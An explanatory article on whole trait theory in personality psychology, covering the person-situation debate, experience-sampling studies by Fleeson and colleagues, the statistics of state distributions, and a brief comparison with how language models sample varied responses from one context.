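# Whole trait theory: personality traits as distributions of momentary states, and what this means for describing AI behaviour

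## Traits, states and the dispute over consistent behaviour

Whole trait theory is an account of what a personality trait is. William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme, psychologists at Wake Forest University, developed it to reconcile the fact that people act very differently from one hour to the next with the fact that their typical way of acting stays much the same for weeks. In the theory, a trait such as extraversion is a distribution that shows how often a person acts at each level of extraversion over many occasions.

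If Anna talks all evening at a party and then sits silent through a seminar on Monday, a friend who calls her extraverted could mean that she acts extraverted most of the time, or that she talks more than most people would in the same situation. The seminar counts against the first claim, as would her silence in queues and libraries, but it hardly affects the second, since nearly everyone else at the seminar was silent too. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) uses a similar example. Psychologists argued for more than two decades over how far either kind of claim is true of anybody. The same doubt now applies to descriptions of AI systems, as when a chatbot that somebody has called honest answers candidly on one run and evasively on the next.

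### States, and how researchers record them

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes how people differ by giving everyone a position on five broad dimensions. Extraversion covers sociable, assertive and talkative behaviour; agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation; conscientiousness covers order, effort and reliability. The fourth is emotional stability, which many researchers score in reverse as neuroticism, and the fifth is called openness to experience or intellect. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* points out that psychologists built these traits to capture lasting differences between people, so a trait score contains no information about how one person changes from moment to moment.

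A personality state is how strongly a person's behaviour, feeling and thought express a trait at one moment. It has the same content as the trait but covers less time. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* lists earlier work in which a "state" meant anything from the current moment to the past week, so two studies of states have not always measured the same thing.

Researchers usually collect states through experience sampling, in which they ask people several times a day, in ordinary life, what they are doing and how they are acting. In the design that Fleeson describes, participants carry a small device for a few weeks and rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how well each of the five traits describes their current behaviour. Some studies break a trait into several items. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, participants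 placed their behaviour of the last half hour between outgoing and unsociable, between assertive and unassertive, and between talkative and quiet, and the researchers averaged the three answers into one extraversion state. Because these are self-ratings, they record people's impressions of their own behaviour, which may include moods that nobody else could have seen.

### Ten ratings

Suppose Anna answers ten times and her extraversion ratings, in order, are 3, 1, 2, 7, 1, 4, 2, 6, 1, 3. The 7 is from the party and one of the 1s is from the seminar. Her density distribution is how often she gave each rating: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, and one each of 4, 6 and 7.

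A distribution parameter is a number that summarises such a record. The mean is the sum divided by the count, here 30 divided by 10, or 3. The standard deviation measures spread around the mean. Subtract 3 from each rating, square the differences, and they add up to 40; divide by ten to get 4, the variance, and take the square root to get 2. (Researchers who treat the ten as a sample from a longer record divide by nine, which gives 2.1.)

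Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Anna's skew is about 0.8, and the positive sign means her distribution stretches further above the mean than below it. Kurtosis is calculated the same way but with fourth powers, so the ratings furthest from the mean affect it most. Anna's is about 2.4, compared with 3 for the bell-shaped normal distribution. The tail is the rare, extreme end of a distribution, in her case the single 7 and perhaps the 6.

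Why bother with four numbers? Compare Anna with Ben, who gives five ratings of 1 and five of 5.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| Skew | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 2.4 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 7 | 5 |

By mean and standard deviation alone, Anna and Ben seem to be the same kind of person, but Anna occasionally dominates a room and Ben, on this record, never does.

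Anna's standard deviation of 2 measures within-person variability, which is how much one person's states differ from that person's own average. Between-person variability is how much people's averages differ from one another. If two other people, Carla and David, average 4 and 5, the three averages have a standard deviation of about 0.8. If Carla and David also vary as much as Anna does, each person's states vary much more from one occasion to the next than the averages vary from person to person.

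Researchers often express the balance as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in a set of ratings that lies between people. For the three invented people, it is roughly 0.67 divided by 4.67, or .14. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports real values of .18 to .33 for Big Five states, so most of the variance in how people act lies within each person, and the invented case exaggerates this only a little.

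### Mischel's challenge

Psychologists knew about this variability long before they had devices to record it. In 1968 Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of studies that had compared the same people's behaviour in different situations. Such studies use the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to +1. A correlation near +1 means that people keep their relative positions, so those who talk most at the party also talk most in the seminar. If the correlation is near zero, how much someone talks at the party compared with others doesn't predict where they will rank in the seminar. In Fleeson's summary, the correlations that Mischel reviewed were no higher than about .3 to .4.

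The problem was already forty years old. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp, with daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about .14. The result shocked Newcomb, who went on to become a social psychologist.

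Many readers took Mischel to have shown that traits barely exist and that situations govern behaviour. In *Personality Dynamics*, Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021) break this inference into two steps, first that a "personality coefficient" of .3 means traits predict behaviour poorly, and second that the variability must therefore come from something other than the person. The second step is weak because the roughly nine tenths of the variance that a correlation of .3 leaves unexplained also includes measurement error and differences in how people react to the same event.

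Situations don't predict behaviour much better than traits do when both are measured on the same scale. The psychologist David Funder makes this argument in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton. He and Daniel Ozer reanalysed famous experiments on attitude change, helping and obedience, converting the effect of each situation into a correlation. Being in a hurry, for example, correlated −.39 with stopping to help a stranger. The effects ranged from .36 to .42 in size, and a later review of social psychology found a typical effect of .21. So .4 is about the strongest effect a single cause of behaviour has in these experiments, whether that cause is a trait or a situation.

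Funder and Fleeson read the same range of correlations differently. Funder expects that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at the licensing office. Fleeson says that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. At a correlation of .4, their views differ less than they seem to. In a room of twenty, the most talkative guest is more likely than any other guest to be the most talkative next time, but it will probably be someone else.

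### Epstein's reply

Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that researchers had been wrong to correlate single acts, because one act on one occasion is a poor sample of a person's behaviour. Behaviour averaged over enough occasions is stable, and Buss and Craik (1983) note in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* that 12 to 14 days were enough in Epstein's studies. Anna's record shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Her rating goes from 2 to 7 to 1 on successive occasions, but her first five ratings average 2.8 and her last five average 3.2.

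The Spearman-Brown formula from test theory gives the size of the effect. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at *r*, then averages over *k* comparable occasions correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With Mischel's .3 and fourteen occasions, the result is .86. With Newcomb's .14 and his 21 situations, it is .77. By this calculation, the data that led Newcomb to leave the field were compatible with quite stable differences between the boys, provided that long stretches of camp life were compared with each other.

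Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 for each person. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but the same people's mean levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Some people were more consistent than others, and those who were consistent across one pair of situations tended to be consistent across other pairs.

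Mischel never disputed that averages are stable, but he objected that they leave out how a person's behaviour varies with the situation. He imagines two people with the same overall level of aggression. One is aggressive towards those he has power over and friendly towards those who have power over him; the other does the reverse. If each keeps to his pattern every time anyone observes him, the pattern is surely part of his personality, but the average doesn't show it. The objection also applies to distributions. Two such men could have identical distributions, because a distribution records how often each level of aggression occurred but not who was in the room. Whole trait theorists need something besides the distribution to deal with this, and they look for it in the goals and situations that produce each state.

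Fleeson concludes that both sides of the dispute were right, but about different quantities. To predict what Anna will do at three o'clock, it is best to study the situation and how she reacts to it, but her trait is the better guide to her average behaviour over next month. Fleeson tested this claim about averages in his 2001 studies of everyday behaviour.

### Traits as frequencies of acts

If traits predict averages, a trait may simply be a tally of acts, as David Buss and Kenneth Craik proposed in 1983. In their act-frequency approach, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, compared with a norm for acts of that kind. She can be arrogant without acting that way every time, and observers settle a disagreement about her by counting her arrogant acts.

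Buss and Craik relied on students to decide which acts count as examples of a disposition. For dominance, the students thought of the most dominant people they knew and wrote down things those people had done. The researchers trimmed the lists to 100 acts for each of six dispositions, and panels of judges rated how good an example each act was. The judges rated "I forbade her to leave the room" as a central example of dominance and "I walked ahead of everybody else" as a marginal one. The average correlation between two judges' dominance ratings was only .20, but the pooled ratings of all 79 judges reached a reliability of .95, which follows from the Spearman-Brown formula when it is applied to judges instead of occasions. What counts as "dominant" therefore depends on the panel, and a single judge could draw the boundary quite differently.

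Buss and Craik gave traits no explanatory role. Brittle glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and the word "brittle" only sums up its tendency to shatter. Likewise, saying that someone issued a command because she is dominant explains nothing. Whole trait theory keeps their tally of acts, but its distribution of graded states also records how strongly a person acted each time. Unlike Buss and Craik's account, it adds a second component to the trait, the psychological processes that cause the states.

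A language model defines a probability distribution over its possible responses. The model takes in a context, which is everything it receives before it responds, including instructions, conversation, documents and the tools it can use. From the context it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the response is complete. The context therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole responses, and each run draws one response from it. If the first word of an answer is "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3, about thirty runs in a hundred will open with "No". Such differences among responses to the same context are called sampling variation. Engineers can reduce it with a setting called temperature.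 At the lowest value, the procedure always picks the most likely token, and repeated runs come out nearly alike. Changing the context, even by adding one instruction, changes the probabilities themselves. An experimenter can measure this effect separately from sampling variation by running the same context a thousand times, changing one line, and running it a thousand times more. Nobody can send Anna back to the same party a thousand times to find out how much of her talking was due to chance and how much to the party.

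## Fleeson's 2001 studies of everyday behaviour

Anna's party is a single event, but a researcher can build up her distribution by asking about many of her waking hours over a month. Fleeson did this with students in three experience-sampling studies, each two to three weeks long, and reported the results in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (2001). The descriptive half of whole trait theory is based on this paper.

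Fleeson set out four conditions the records would have to meet before psychologists had reason to prefer whole distributions to averages. The typical person's distribution would have to be wide, because an average leaves out very little of a narrow one. Single states would have to be hard to predict and averages easy to predict. At least one parameter besides the mean would have to be stable, or psychologists could learn nothing lasting about the person from the rest of the distribution. The variability would also have to depend on people's circumstances, in ways that differed from person to person, since otherwise it might be noise.

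### Five reports a day

Several times a day, participants in all three studies rated their behaviour over the previous hour on 7-point scales. The scales used adjectives that Lewis Goldberg had published in 1992 as markers of the Big Five traits. Because psychologists commonly use these adjectives to describe the traits, a researcher can compare the resulting distribution of ratings directly with the trait.

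A year later, Fleeson, Malanos and Achille reused part of the 2001 data in *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect* and described the reporting routine in detail. Forty-six students took part as a requirement of an introductory psychology course. They carried Palm Pilots, which were hand-held computers, and reported at noon, 3 p.m., 6 p.m., 9 p.m. and midnight for 13 days, giving up to 65 reports each. Each report took a minute or two. The students had to download their answers every two days, and the researchers contacted those who missed a download. The researchers excluded the four students who gave fewer than 20 valid reports.

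Each report on this schedule covered only the previous hour, so there are no data on behaviour before 11 a.m. or between noon and 2 p.m. These gaps probably matter little for comparing one week with the next, since they are the same in both weeks. They matter more for claims about how often a student acts extraverted, because the evidence covers only certain hours, mostly in the afternoon and evening.

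### How much one person varies

The typical student showed nearly all levels of all five traits during the study. Summarizing the results, Fleeson and colleagues wrote that this took only "a matter of days" for extraversion.

In the 2004 article, Fleeson uses two hypothetical people to show why the width matters. One has a narrow distribution around the middle of the extraversion scale, so "moderately extraverted" describes that person at almost any hour. The other's reports are spread over the whole scale, so the same label would be accurate only occasionally. The students' records looked much more like the second person's.

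A standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 7 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so Fleeson used two comparisons. The first was with emotion, since most people think of happiness and distress as temporary. The typical student's behaviour on the five traits changed from one occasion to the next about as much as the student's positive and negative feelings did, which gave no reason to treat behaviour as more settled than emotion.

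For each trait, Fleeson also compared the typical student's standard deviation across reports with the standard deviation of the students' averages. A typical student's behaviour varied more from hour to hour than the averages varied from student to student. This within-person variability was close to the total variability of all the reports.

*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a larger study by other researchers, followed more than 900 people for six days and also used Big Five ratings. The typical person's standard deviation was 1.35 for extraversion, the most variable trait, and 1.01 for agreeableness, the least variable. Differences between people made up 16 percent of the variance in extraversion and 26 percent in agreeableness and neuroticism. Because 84 percent of the variance in extraversion lay within people, pooling everyone's extraversion reports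 would give a standard deviation only about 9 percent larger than that of a typical individual (1 divided by the square root of 0.84 is 1.09).

The ranking of the traits may partly reflect how the items were worded. A person can go from "quiet" to "talkative" within minutes, but probably not from "distrustful" to "trusting", and the study explains the low figure for agreeableness in a similar way. The general result doesn't depend on the ranking, because every trait varied more within people than between them. It does depend on self-ratings, and a person who favours the ends of every scale would look more variable than one who doesn't. To check for this, *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* had participants rate unrelated images as well, and other researchers have used outside observers.

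### From single reports to weekly averages

With this much variation, one report is a poor guide to another from the same person. Fleeson found low correlations between single states, as Mischel's work would predict. In the later study, 16 percent of the variance in extraversion lay between people, so two randomly chosen reports from each person should correlate at about .16, and one would account for less than 3 percent of the variance in the other.

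Students' averages, by contrast, were highly consistent from one period to the next. Fleeson divided each person's reports into equal periods, such as Week 1 and Week 2, and calculated their average for each period. For each trait, the correlation between the two sets of averages shows how well the students kept their positions relative to one another. On a chart of the first week's averages for extraversion against the second week's, the points lay close to a straight line. The correlations were typically around .9, which Fleeson calls "among the highest correlations in psychology".

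This is the split-half method, and researchers can apply it to any parameter, including the standard deviation or the skew, by calculating the parameter separately in each half and correlating the results across people. If they put odd-numbered reports in one half and even-numbered reports in the other, a student with influenza in the second week will have sick days in both halves, and the two averages will agree even if that student is usually much livelier. Dividing by weeks is a harder test, because a temporary condition can make the two averages differ.

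The Spearman-Brown formula shows that single reports can correlate weakly with each other even when their averages correlate at .9. The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest between-person shares from the study of more than 900 people. Thirty-two reports is about half of the 65 a student could have given.

| Reports in each average | Expected correlation if 16% of variance is between people | Expected correlation if 26% is between people |
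|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .26 |
| 5 | .49 | .64 |
| 10 | .66 | .78 |
| 32 | .86 | .92 |

The last row is close to what Fleeson found. The weak correlation between single reports would have been enough to predict roughly how well the weekly averages would agree, provided that the students resembled the later sample. The table also suggests a reason for leaving out students with fewer than 20 reports. They would have had fewer than ten in each half, so their averages would have been much less reliable.

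The formula assumes that an hour in Week 1 resembles an hour in Week 2 as closely as it resembles another hour in Week 1. The students could easily have had sociable weeks and withdrawn weeks, in which case their averages would have drifted and no number of reports per day would have raised the correlation to .9. The finding therefore shows that drift from week to week was small, which the formula only assumes.

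Mood seems to drift more, or at least its averages agree less well. *Approach Motivation*, a set of Personality Project lecture slides on personality and emotion, reports three sets of mood ratings that people made every three hours during the day. Levels of energy or tension one to two weeks apart correlated at .57 to .82. The comparison is rough because the people and questions were different, but it makes it less likely that averaging enough reports would produce a correlation of .9 for every trait or mood.

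Students' averages may be stable from one week to the next partly because their routines are. A student has much the same timetable and room-mates in both weeks. If situations produce behaviour, similar weeks will produce similar averages, and a student who spends every evening in the library will have a low average for extraversion in both. Two weeks of data from one term can't show how much of the stability comes from personality and how much from routine. Personality may also influence the routine, since a student might be in the library because she would rather not be at a party.

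### Two people at a random moment

Suppose Ella's extraversion states over a month average 4.5 and Farid's average 3.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick one moment at random from each person's month, Farid will be acting more extraverted than Ella about 24% of the time.

Farid's state minus Ella's averages −1, because his mean is one point lower. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Farid acts more extraverted than Ella whenever the difference is above zero. Zero is one point above the average difference, which is 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations. A normal distribution has about 24 percent of its area beyond that point, so this happens about a quarter of the time.

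*Traits and Types*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter that reproduces Fleeson's idea of density distributions, likewise observes that the less anxious of two people will sometimes feel more anxious than the other.

The overlap is larger with more realistic figures. If Ella and Farid each had a standard deviation of 1.35, the typical value for extraversion in the study of more than 900 people, Farid would act more extraverted than Ella about 30 percent of the time. The one-point gap between their averages is also unusually large. In that study, people's average extraversion had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so two people picked at random would differ by about two thirds of a point on average. With a gap of that size, the less extraverted person would act more extraverted about 36 percent of the time, and an observer who saw each person once would often rank them wrongly.

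The calculation compares Ella and Farid at separate moments, when she might be in a seminar and he might be at a party. If they were in the same room, they would tend to be lively or quiet together, and the difference between them would vary less. If their states correlate at .5 and each still has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1, and Farid is livelier than Ella about 16 percent of the time.

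Averaging shrinks the overlap much faster. If we average five independent moments from each person, as many as the students reported in a day, Farid's average is higher than Ella's about 6 percent of the time. With 35 moments, a week's worth, this happens less than once in 50,000 weeks. Real hours aren't fully independent (a bad night's sleep can affect a whole day), so the true figure would be higher. Still, a stranger who meets each of them once could easily misjudge which is more extraverted, while a friend who has known both for a term is very unlikely to.

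### Spread and shape

Fleeson found that people differed stably in the variability, skew and kurtosis of their behaviour as well as in their averages, so these parameters describe more than the particular two weeks studied. For example, some students stayed close to their own average in both halves of their reports, while others ranged widely in both. He describes the averages as "almost perfectly stable" and the other parameters only as stable.

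Chance is one reason to expect the difference, because it disturbs some parameters more than others relative to how much people differ on them. In an invented example, students have a typical standard deviation of 1.2, give 32 independent, normally distributed reports in each half, and don't change between halves. Chance shifts each student's half-average by about 0.21 (1.2 divided by the square root of 32). If the students' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, the two halves should correlate at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.045), or .89. Chance shifts each student's standard deviation by less, about 0.15, but people probably also differ less in spread than in average. If their true standard deviations vary by only 0.2, the halves should correlate at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0225), or .64.

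Skew and kurtosis are even harder to estimate, because they depend on cubes and fourth powers of deviations from the mean, which give a few extreme reports a large influence. Under the same assumptions, chance alone shifts skew by about 0.43 and kurtosis by about 0.87 in each half, so the measurement can detect differences in the shape of people's distributions only if those differences are large. A low correlation between halves could therefore mean that the tails of people's distributions change from week to week, or only that 32 reports are too few.

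Fleeson suggested that if people differ reliably in how much they vary, psychologists could use variability as a personality variable alongside the average. In 2004 he asked whether being variable is "a sign of flexibility, a warning sign of incoherent responding to situations, or neither", and left the question open. Psychologists can't answer it from a standard deviation alone, because that leaves out the situation in which each state occurred. Mischel had objected to averages for the same reason.

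### Reactions to company and time of day

Noise could also have produced wide distributions. The students were tapping numbers with a plastic stylus up to five times a day, and some must have tapped carelessly. Fleeson tested whether the variability was more than noise by checking if extraversion varied with the time of day and the number of other people present.

Extraversion changed with the time of day and the company students were in, as expected if the variability is a response to circumstances. Some students reacted more strongly to these cues than others, which fits the idea that personality lies partly in how sensitive people are to them. Students who reacted more strongly also tended to vary more in their extraversion, as expected if differences in sensitivity account for differences in spread.

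Differences in reactivity could by themselves make one student's extraversion more variable than another's. Suppose the number of people around each of two students varies with a standard deviation of 2, and everything else gives each student an extraversion variance of 1. The first student's extraversion rises by 0.1 for each additional person, and the second's by 0.5. Company then adds (0.1 × 2)², or 0.04, to the first student's variance and (0.5 × 2)², or 1, to the second's. The total variances are 1.04 and 2, so the standard deviations are about 1.02 and 1.41.

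However, some of the link between reactivity and variability may come from how they are measured. Researchers usually measure reactivity as a slope, the change in extraversion for each additional person present. This slope equals the correlation between extraversion and the number of people present, multiplied by the standard deviation of extraversion and divided by the standard deviation of the number of people. A student who consistently gives more extreme answers will therefore have both a steeper slope and a larger standard deviation, even if they are no more sensitive to company.

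Fleeson also predicted that if variability comes from sensitivity to the cues of a particular trait, students who vary a lot in extraversion needn't vary a lot in conscientiousness, so the correlations in variability across traits should be weak. A habit of spreading answers widely across the rating scale would affect all five traits. But he found that people whose distribution had a certain feature on one trait, such as a skew, were more likely to have it on the others. That fits a general style of answering at least as well as it fits five separate sensitivities. The reactivity finding is therefore good evidence that the variation isn't all noise, but weaker evidence about why one person varies more than another.

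The number of people present is also partly an effect of extraverted behaviour, because students who feel talkative seek company and lively people attract it. Company and extraversion went together, but we can't tell from the reports how much each influenced the other.

The link between states and happiness is further evidence that states are more than noise. Extraverted people report being happier on average than introverted people, with correlations that typically run from .10 to .70. Fleeson and colleagues found the same pattern within individuals. In the two weeks of Palm Pilot reports, each participant was happier when acting extraverted than when acting introverted. There was reason to expect otherwise. Some theories trace extraverts' happiness to a fixed set point or a fixed sensitivity to pleasant events, neither of which changes from hour to hour. Others predict that people feel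 best when they act in character, so a quiet person should gain little from a talkative hour.

A good mood might have raised both ratings, because the students judged their behaviour and their feelings at the same time. The researchers therefore added a diary study, with weekly reports for ten weeks, and an experiment. In the experiment they told participants to act extraverted or introverted during a ten-minute discussion and asked afterwards how they had felt. The link between acting extraverted and feeling good appeared again in both. Since the researchers decided who acted extraverted, mood beforehand can't explain the experimental result, although participants may have guessed what they were supposed to feel. The finding matters for the distribution view of traits because a momentary state had a consequence that psychologists had associated with the trait. Fleeson and colleagues call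 this correspondence state–trait isomorphism, and they expect it to hold for only some consequences of traits.

### What the 2004 conclusion leaves open

From these results, Fleeson concludes that both sides of the person-situation dispute were right, the critics of traits about single moments and the defenders about averages. He writes that "there is no longer any need for debate". The Spearman-Brown table may explain why neither side had to give up any data. A single formula connects the evidence in its first row, which Mischel's readers found so damaging, with Epstein's reply in its last row.

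Fleeson also advises psychologists to use traits "without apology", and cites their record of predicting distress, career success, marital satisfaction and length of life. Most of these outcomes build up over years. A career depends on thousands of working days, so a trait that only weakly predicts behaviour on any one day can still do much to predict career success.

Reconciling the two sides doesn't explain the behaviour, however. Saying that Ella's states centre on 4.5 summarises how she has acted, but it explains her behaviour no more than a tally of her acts would. The distribution also doesn't explain why she is at 6 at nine in the evening and at 2 the next morning. Fleeson says that traits cannot explain why a person acts differently on different occasions, and he leaves that question to research on how people perceive and react to situations. The 2001 studies made a start with two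 cues and one trait. They leave out what Ella was trying to do at nine o'clock, and they don't explain why company should affect her more than it affects Farid.

In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) defined a trait to include the mechanisms by which people react differently to situations, an explanation that had been missing.

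## Fifteen field studies and a laboratory test with observers

Whole trait theory is right only if the distribution of a person's states is the same trait that questionnaires measure. Ella's average for one week may predict her average for the next, but neither average shows whether she would score as extraverted on a questionnaire, where she reports once what she is like in general. If her answer had little to do with how she acts from day to day, her distribution would still be a stable fact about her, but it wouldn't be the trait that predicts career success and length of life in the research Fleeson cites.

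### Questionnaire scores and daily behaviour

Fleeson and Gallagher (2009) combined fifteen experience-sampling studies in a meta-analysis to test whether trait scores predict everyday behaviour. The studies ran over eight years and collected more than 20,000 reports from about 500 participants, or roughly 40 per person. Hardly anyone had previously compared trait scores with a representative sample of what people do in ordinary life, even though many psychologists believed that traits don't predict behaviour.

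Participants first filled in a standard personality questionnaire. Then, several times a day for several days, they rated how well trait adjectives described their behaviour. According to *How Stable, Really?* (Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022), each rating covered the previous half hour, and Fleeson and Gallagher calculated several numbers from each person's ratings, including the mean, the median (the middle rating), the mode (the most frequent one) and the standard deviation. Fleeson and Gallagher then correlated the questionnaire scores with each of these numbers across people.

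Questionnaire scores correlated with average states at .42 to .56, depending on the trait, and at nearly .60 in the studies that met stricter criteria. With a correlation of .5, if we pick two people at random, the one with the higher questionnaire score will also have the higher average state about two times in three. That is well above chance, but it leaves three quarters of the variance in people's averages unexplained.

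The same questionnaire would be much worse at predicting a person's state in a single half hour. If differences between people account for a fifth of the variance in states, a score that correlates at .5 with an average of 40 reports should correlate at only about .23 with one report. (Correcting .5 for the small chance variation left in the average gives .52, and multiplying by the square root of 0.2 gives .23.) A psychologist who observed each person once would find a correlation even lower than the ones Mischel reviewed, even though the questionnaire predicts averages fairly well.

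The correlation with averages may be limited because a few days can be untypical of someone's life, or because people misremember how they usually act. They may also be answering a different question, since "extraverted" is as ambiguous for Anna when she fills in a questionnaire as it was for her friend. If she compares herself with the rest of the seminar, she can score high even in a week of seminars, when her average state is low.

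Questionnaire scores predicted several other features of people's distributions. According to Gori and colleagues, people with higher emotional stability varied less in that trait, while people with higher scores on intellect varied more in intellect. Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues (2021) point out in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* that there was no such link for conscientiousness. The rating scale could explain some of the result for emotional stability, because a person who is nearly always calm has little room to report being calmer.

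If a trait is linked to how widely a person's states vary, the link matters most for their highest and lowest states. Suppose Grace scores high on emotional stability, and her states average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Henry scores low, and his states average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If both distributions are normal, Henry is at 2 or below on about one occasion in 21. If he had Grace's standard deviation but kept his own average, he would be that low on only one occasion in 160, so his wider spread makes such moments nearly eight times as common. Grace is that low on about one occasion in 11,000.

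A person's most extreme report is harder to predict than their average, however, because it depends on one occasion. Suppose people's true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each person's states have a standard deviation of 1. Over 40 reports, chance typically shifts someone's average by about 0.16 but their highest report by nearly 0.5. A questionnaire that correlates at .5 with the average would then correlate at about .4 with the highest report and, by symmetry, with the lowest.

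### Ratings by observers in a laboratory

Participants described themselves in both the questionnaires and the momentary reports. A man who thinks of himself as outgoing may choose "talkative" on the questionnaire and again in a momentary report, even if he hasn't talked more than anyone else. The field studies also couldn't separate the effects of people's traits from those of their routines, such as a student's evenings in the library.

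In *Trait enactments as density distributions*, Fleeson and Law (2015) dealt with both problems by moving experience sampling into the laboratory. Each of 97 people, called targets, attended 20 one-hour sessions, and 183 observers rated their behaviour. The researchers controlled the setting, so targets could not choose to spend the sessions alone reading. If people's averages were stable only because their surroundings were stable, the differences between targets should have largely disappeared.

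The parameters of the targets' distributions were highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. This is lower than the 2001 averages, but it is based on 20 sessions rather than 65 reports. If each side of the comparison contained ten sessions, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that two single sessions correlated at about .29, and that averages of 32 sessions, about half of 65, would have correlated at about .93. If so, the targets were at least as consistent as the students had been in ordinary life.

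Fleeson and Law conclude that the consistency came from the actors rather than their situations. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that people remain consistent without their usual routines. In ordinary life, routines could still add to the consistency, for instance when a quiet student takes a quiet job. Researchers also cannot fully control a situation that contains other people, because a lively actor will get livelier replies than a silent one in the same room.

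The observers' ratings also showed that people's variability isn't just an impression they have of themselves. Most of the variation in the ratings was within targets, as it had been in self-reports. The targets' behaviour changed rapidly in these sessions even though it affected other people.

But a careless observer who gives the same target a 3 one day and a 6 the next makes that target seem more variable. To rule this out, we need to know whether different people notice the same changes. Jayawickreme describes a study of this question in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants did 22 activities, including bingo, Twister, telling embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics. After each activity, the participant and two observers rated the participant's behaviour using the same words.

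When participants' self-ratings changed between activities, the observers' ratings tended to change with them. Some of this agreement could have come from shared expectations. Everyone expects people to be livelier at Twister than in a discussion of medical ethics, so an observer could give the expected rating without watching. But after the researchers took such expectations into account, the observers still tracked changes in how each participant acted. They were most accurate for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and less accurate for agreeableness and emotional stability. The lower accuracy for emotional stability is unsurprising, since people can be anxious without showing it.

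Laboratory studies can't measure how much people vary in an ordinary week, because researchers choose the activities. Researchers who alternate bingo with discussions of medical ethics will see more variation than researchers who schedule 20 similar discussions, even with the same participants.

### What averaged states add to a questionnaire

Many researchers assumed that asking someone 40 times how they are acting would be more accurate than asking once what they are like, because a person rating the last half hour doesn't have to remember a year or sum up a whole life. Finnigan and Vazire (2018) tested this assumption with informants, people who know the participant and describe his or her personality. If averaged states capture what someone is really like, they should help predict informants' descriptions even when the researcher already has the person's questionnaire score.

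In two samples, averaged states tended to correlate with informants' descriptions, but less strongly than questionnaire scores did. Once the researchers took the questionnaire into account, the averaged states added no significant information. Finnigan and Vazire suggest that momentary self-reports may contain more bias than psychologists had believed.

A measure can correlate with an outcome and still add almost nothing to what another measure already explains. As an invented example, suppose the questionnaire correlates at .40 with informants' descriptions, averaged states correlate with them at .25, and the two self-reports correlate with each other at .50. The questionnaire alone explains 16 percent of the variance in the descriptions, and both together explain 16.3 percent, because the questionnaire already contains nearly all the information that the averaged states carry about how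 others see the person.

Breil, Schweppe and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in five studies with 806 people in total. They used several sampling schedules, including one in which particular events prompted the reports, and again found that averaged self-reports of states did not help to predict informants' general descriptions beyond the participants' own questionnaires. In one of the studies, peers also rated the participants' momentary states, and the averages of those ratings did help. The weakness therefore seems to come more from who does the rating than from averaging momentary reports, although only one study supports this.

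Informants are also an imperfect standard. A colleague sees Anna at work but not at home, and may call her shy partly because she calls herself shy. Informants answer the same kind of general questions that Anna answers on the questionnaire, so their answers may agree with hers partly because both reflect her reputation. Breil and colleagues discuss whether informants' descriptions are a suitable test.

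These results count against the idea that self-reported states are a better way to measure someone's average. *Predicting More Behavior More of the Time*, a preprint that compares how well several trait measures predict behaviour, also notes little evidence that averaged states are closer to behaviour than questionnaires are. Fleeson and Law's experiment can't settle the question, because it tested whether observers see stable and variable behaviour, not whether a target's own momentary reports improve on a questionnaire. It still supports the central claim of the distribution view, since observers found both stability and variability without relying on self-reports.

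The objection also concerns only the mean, which is the same for Anna and Ben even though their distributions differ.

The findings are harder to reconcile with defining a trait as the average of a person's states, because questionnaire scores and averaged states don't agree closely enough. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* reports correlations of .39 to .64 between them, and the two also differed in what they predicted. Measurement error would cause some disagreement. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .8 and the averaged states .9, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only .85. The observed correlations are well below that, so under these assumptions the questionnaire measures something besides the average of recent states, perhaps including how people compare themselves with others.

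### How much variation lies within people

In later studies, the share of variance that lies between people, or intraclass correlation, ranges from about a sixth to two thirds, and the rest lies within people.

| Study | Participants | Between-person share |
|---|---|---|
| *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* | More than 900 people | .16 to .26 |
| Earlier work cited in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* | Various | .18 to .33 |
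| Everyday-life study in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* | 1,596 people | .48 to .58 |
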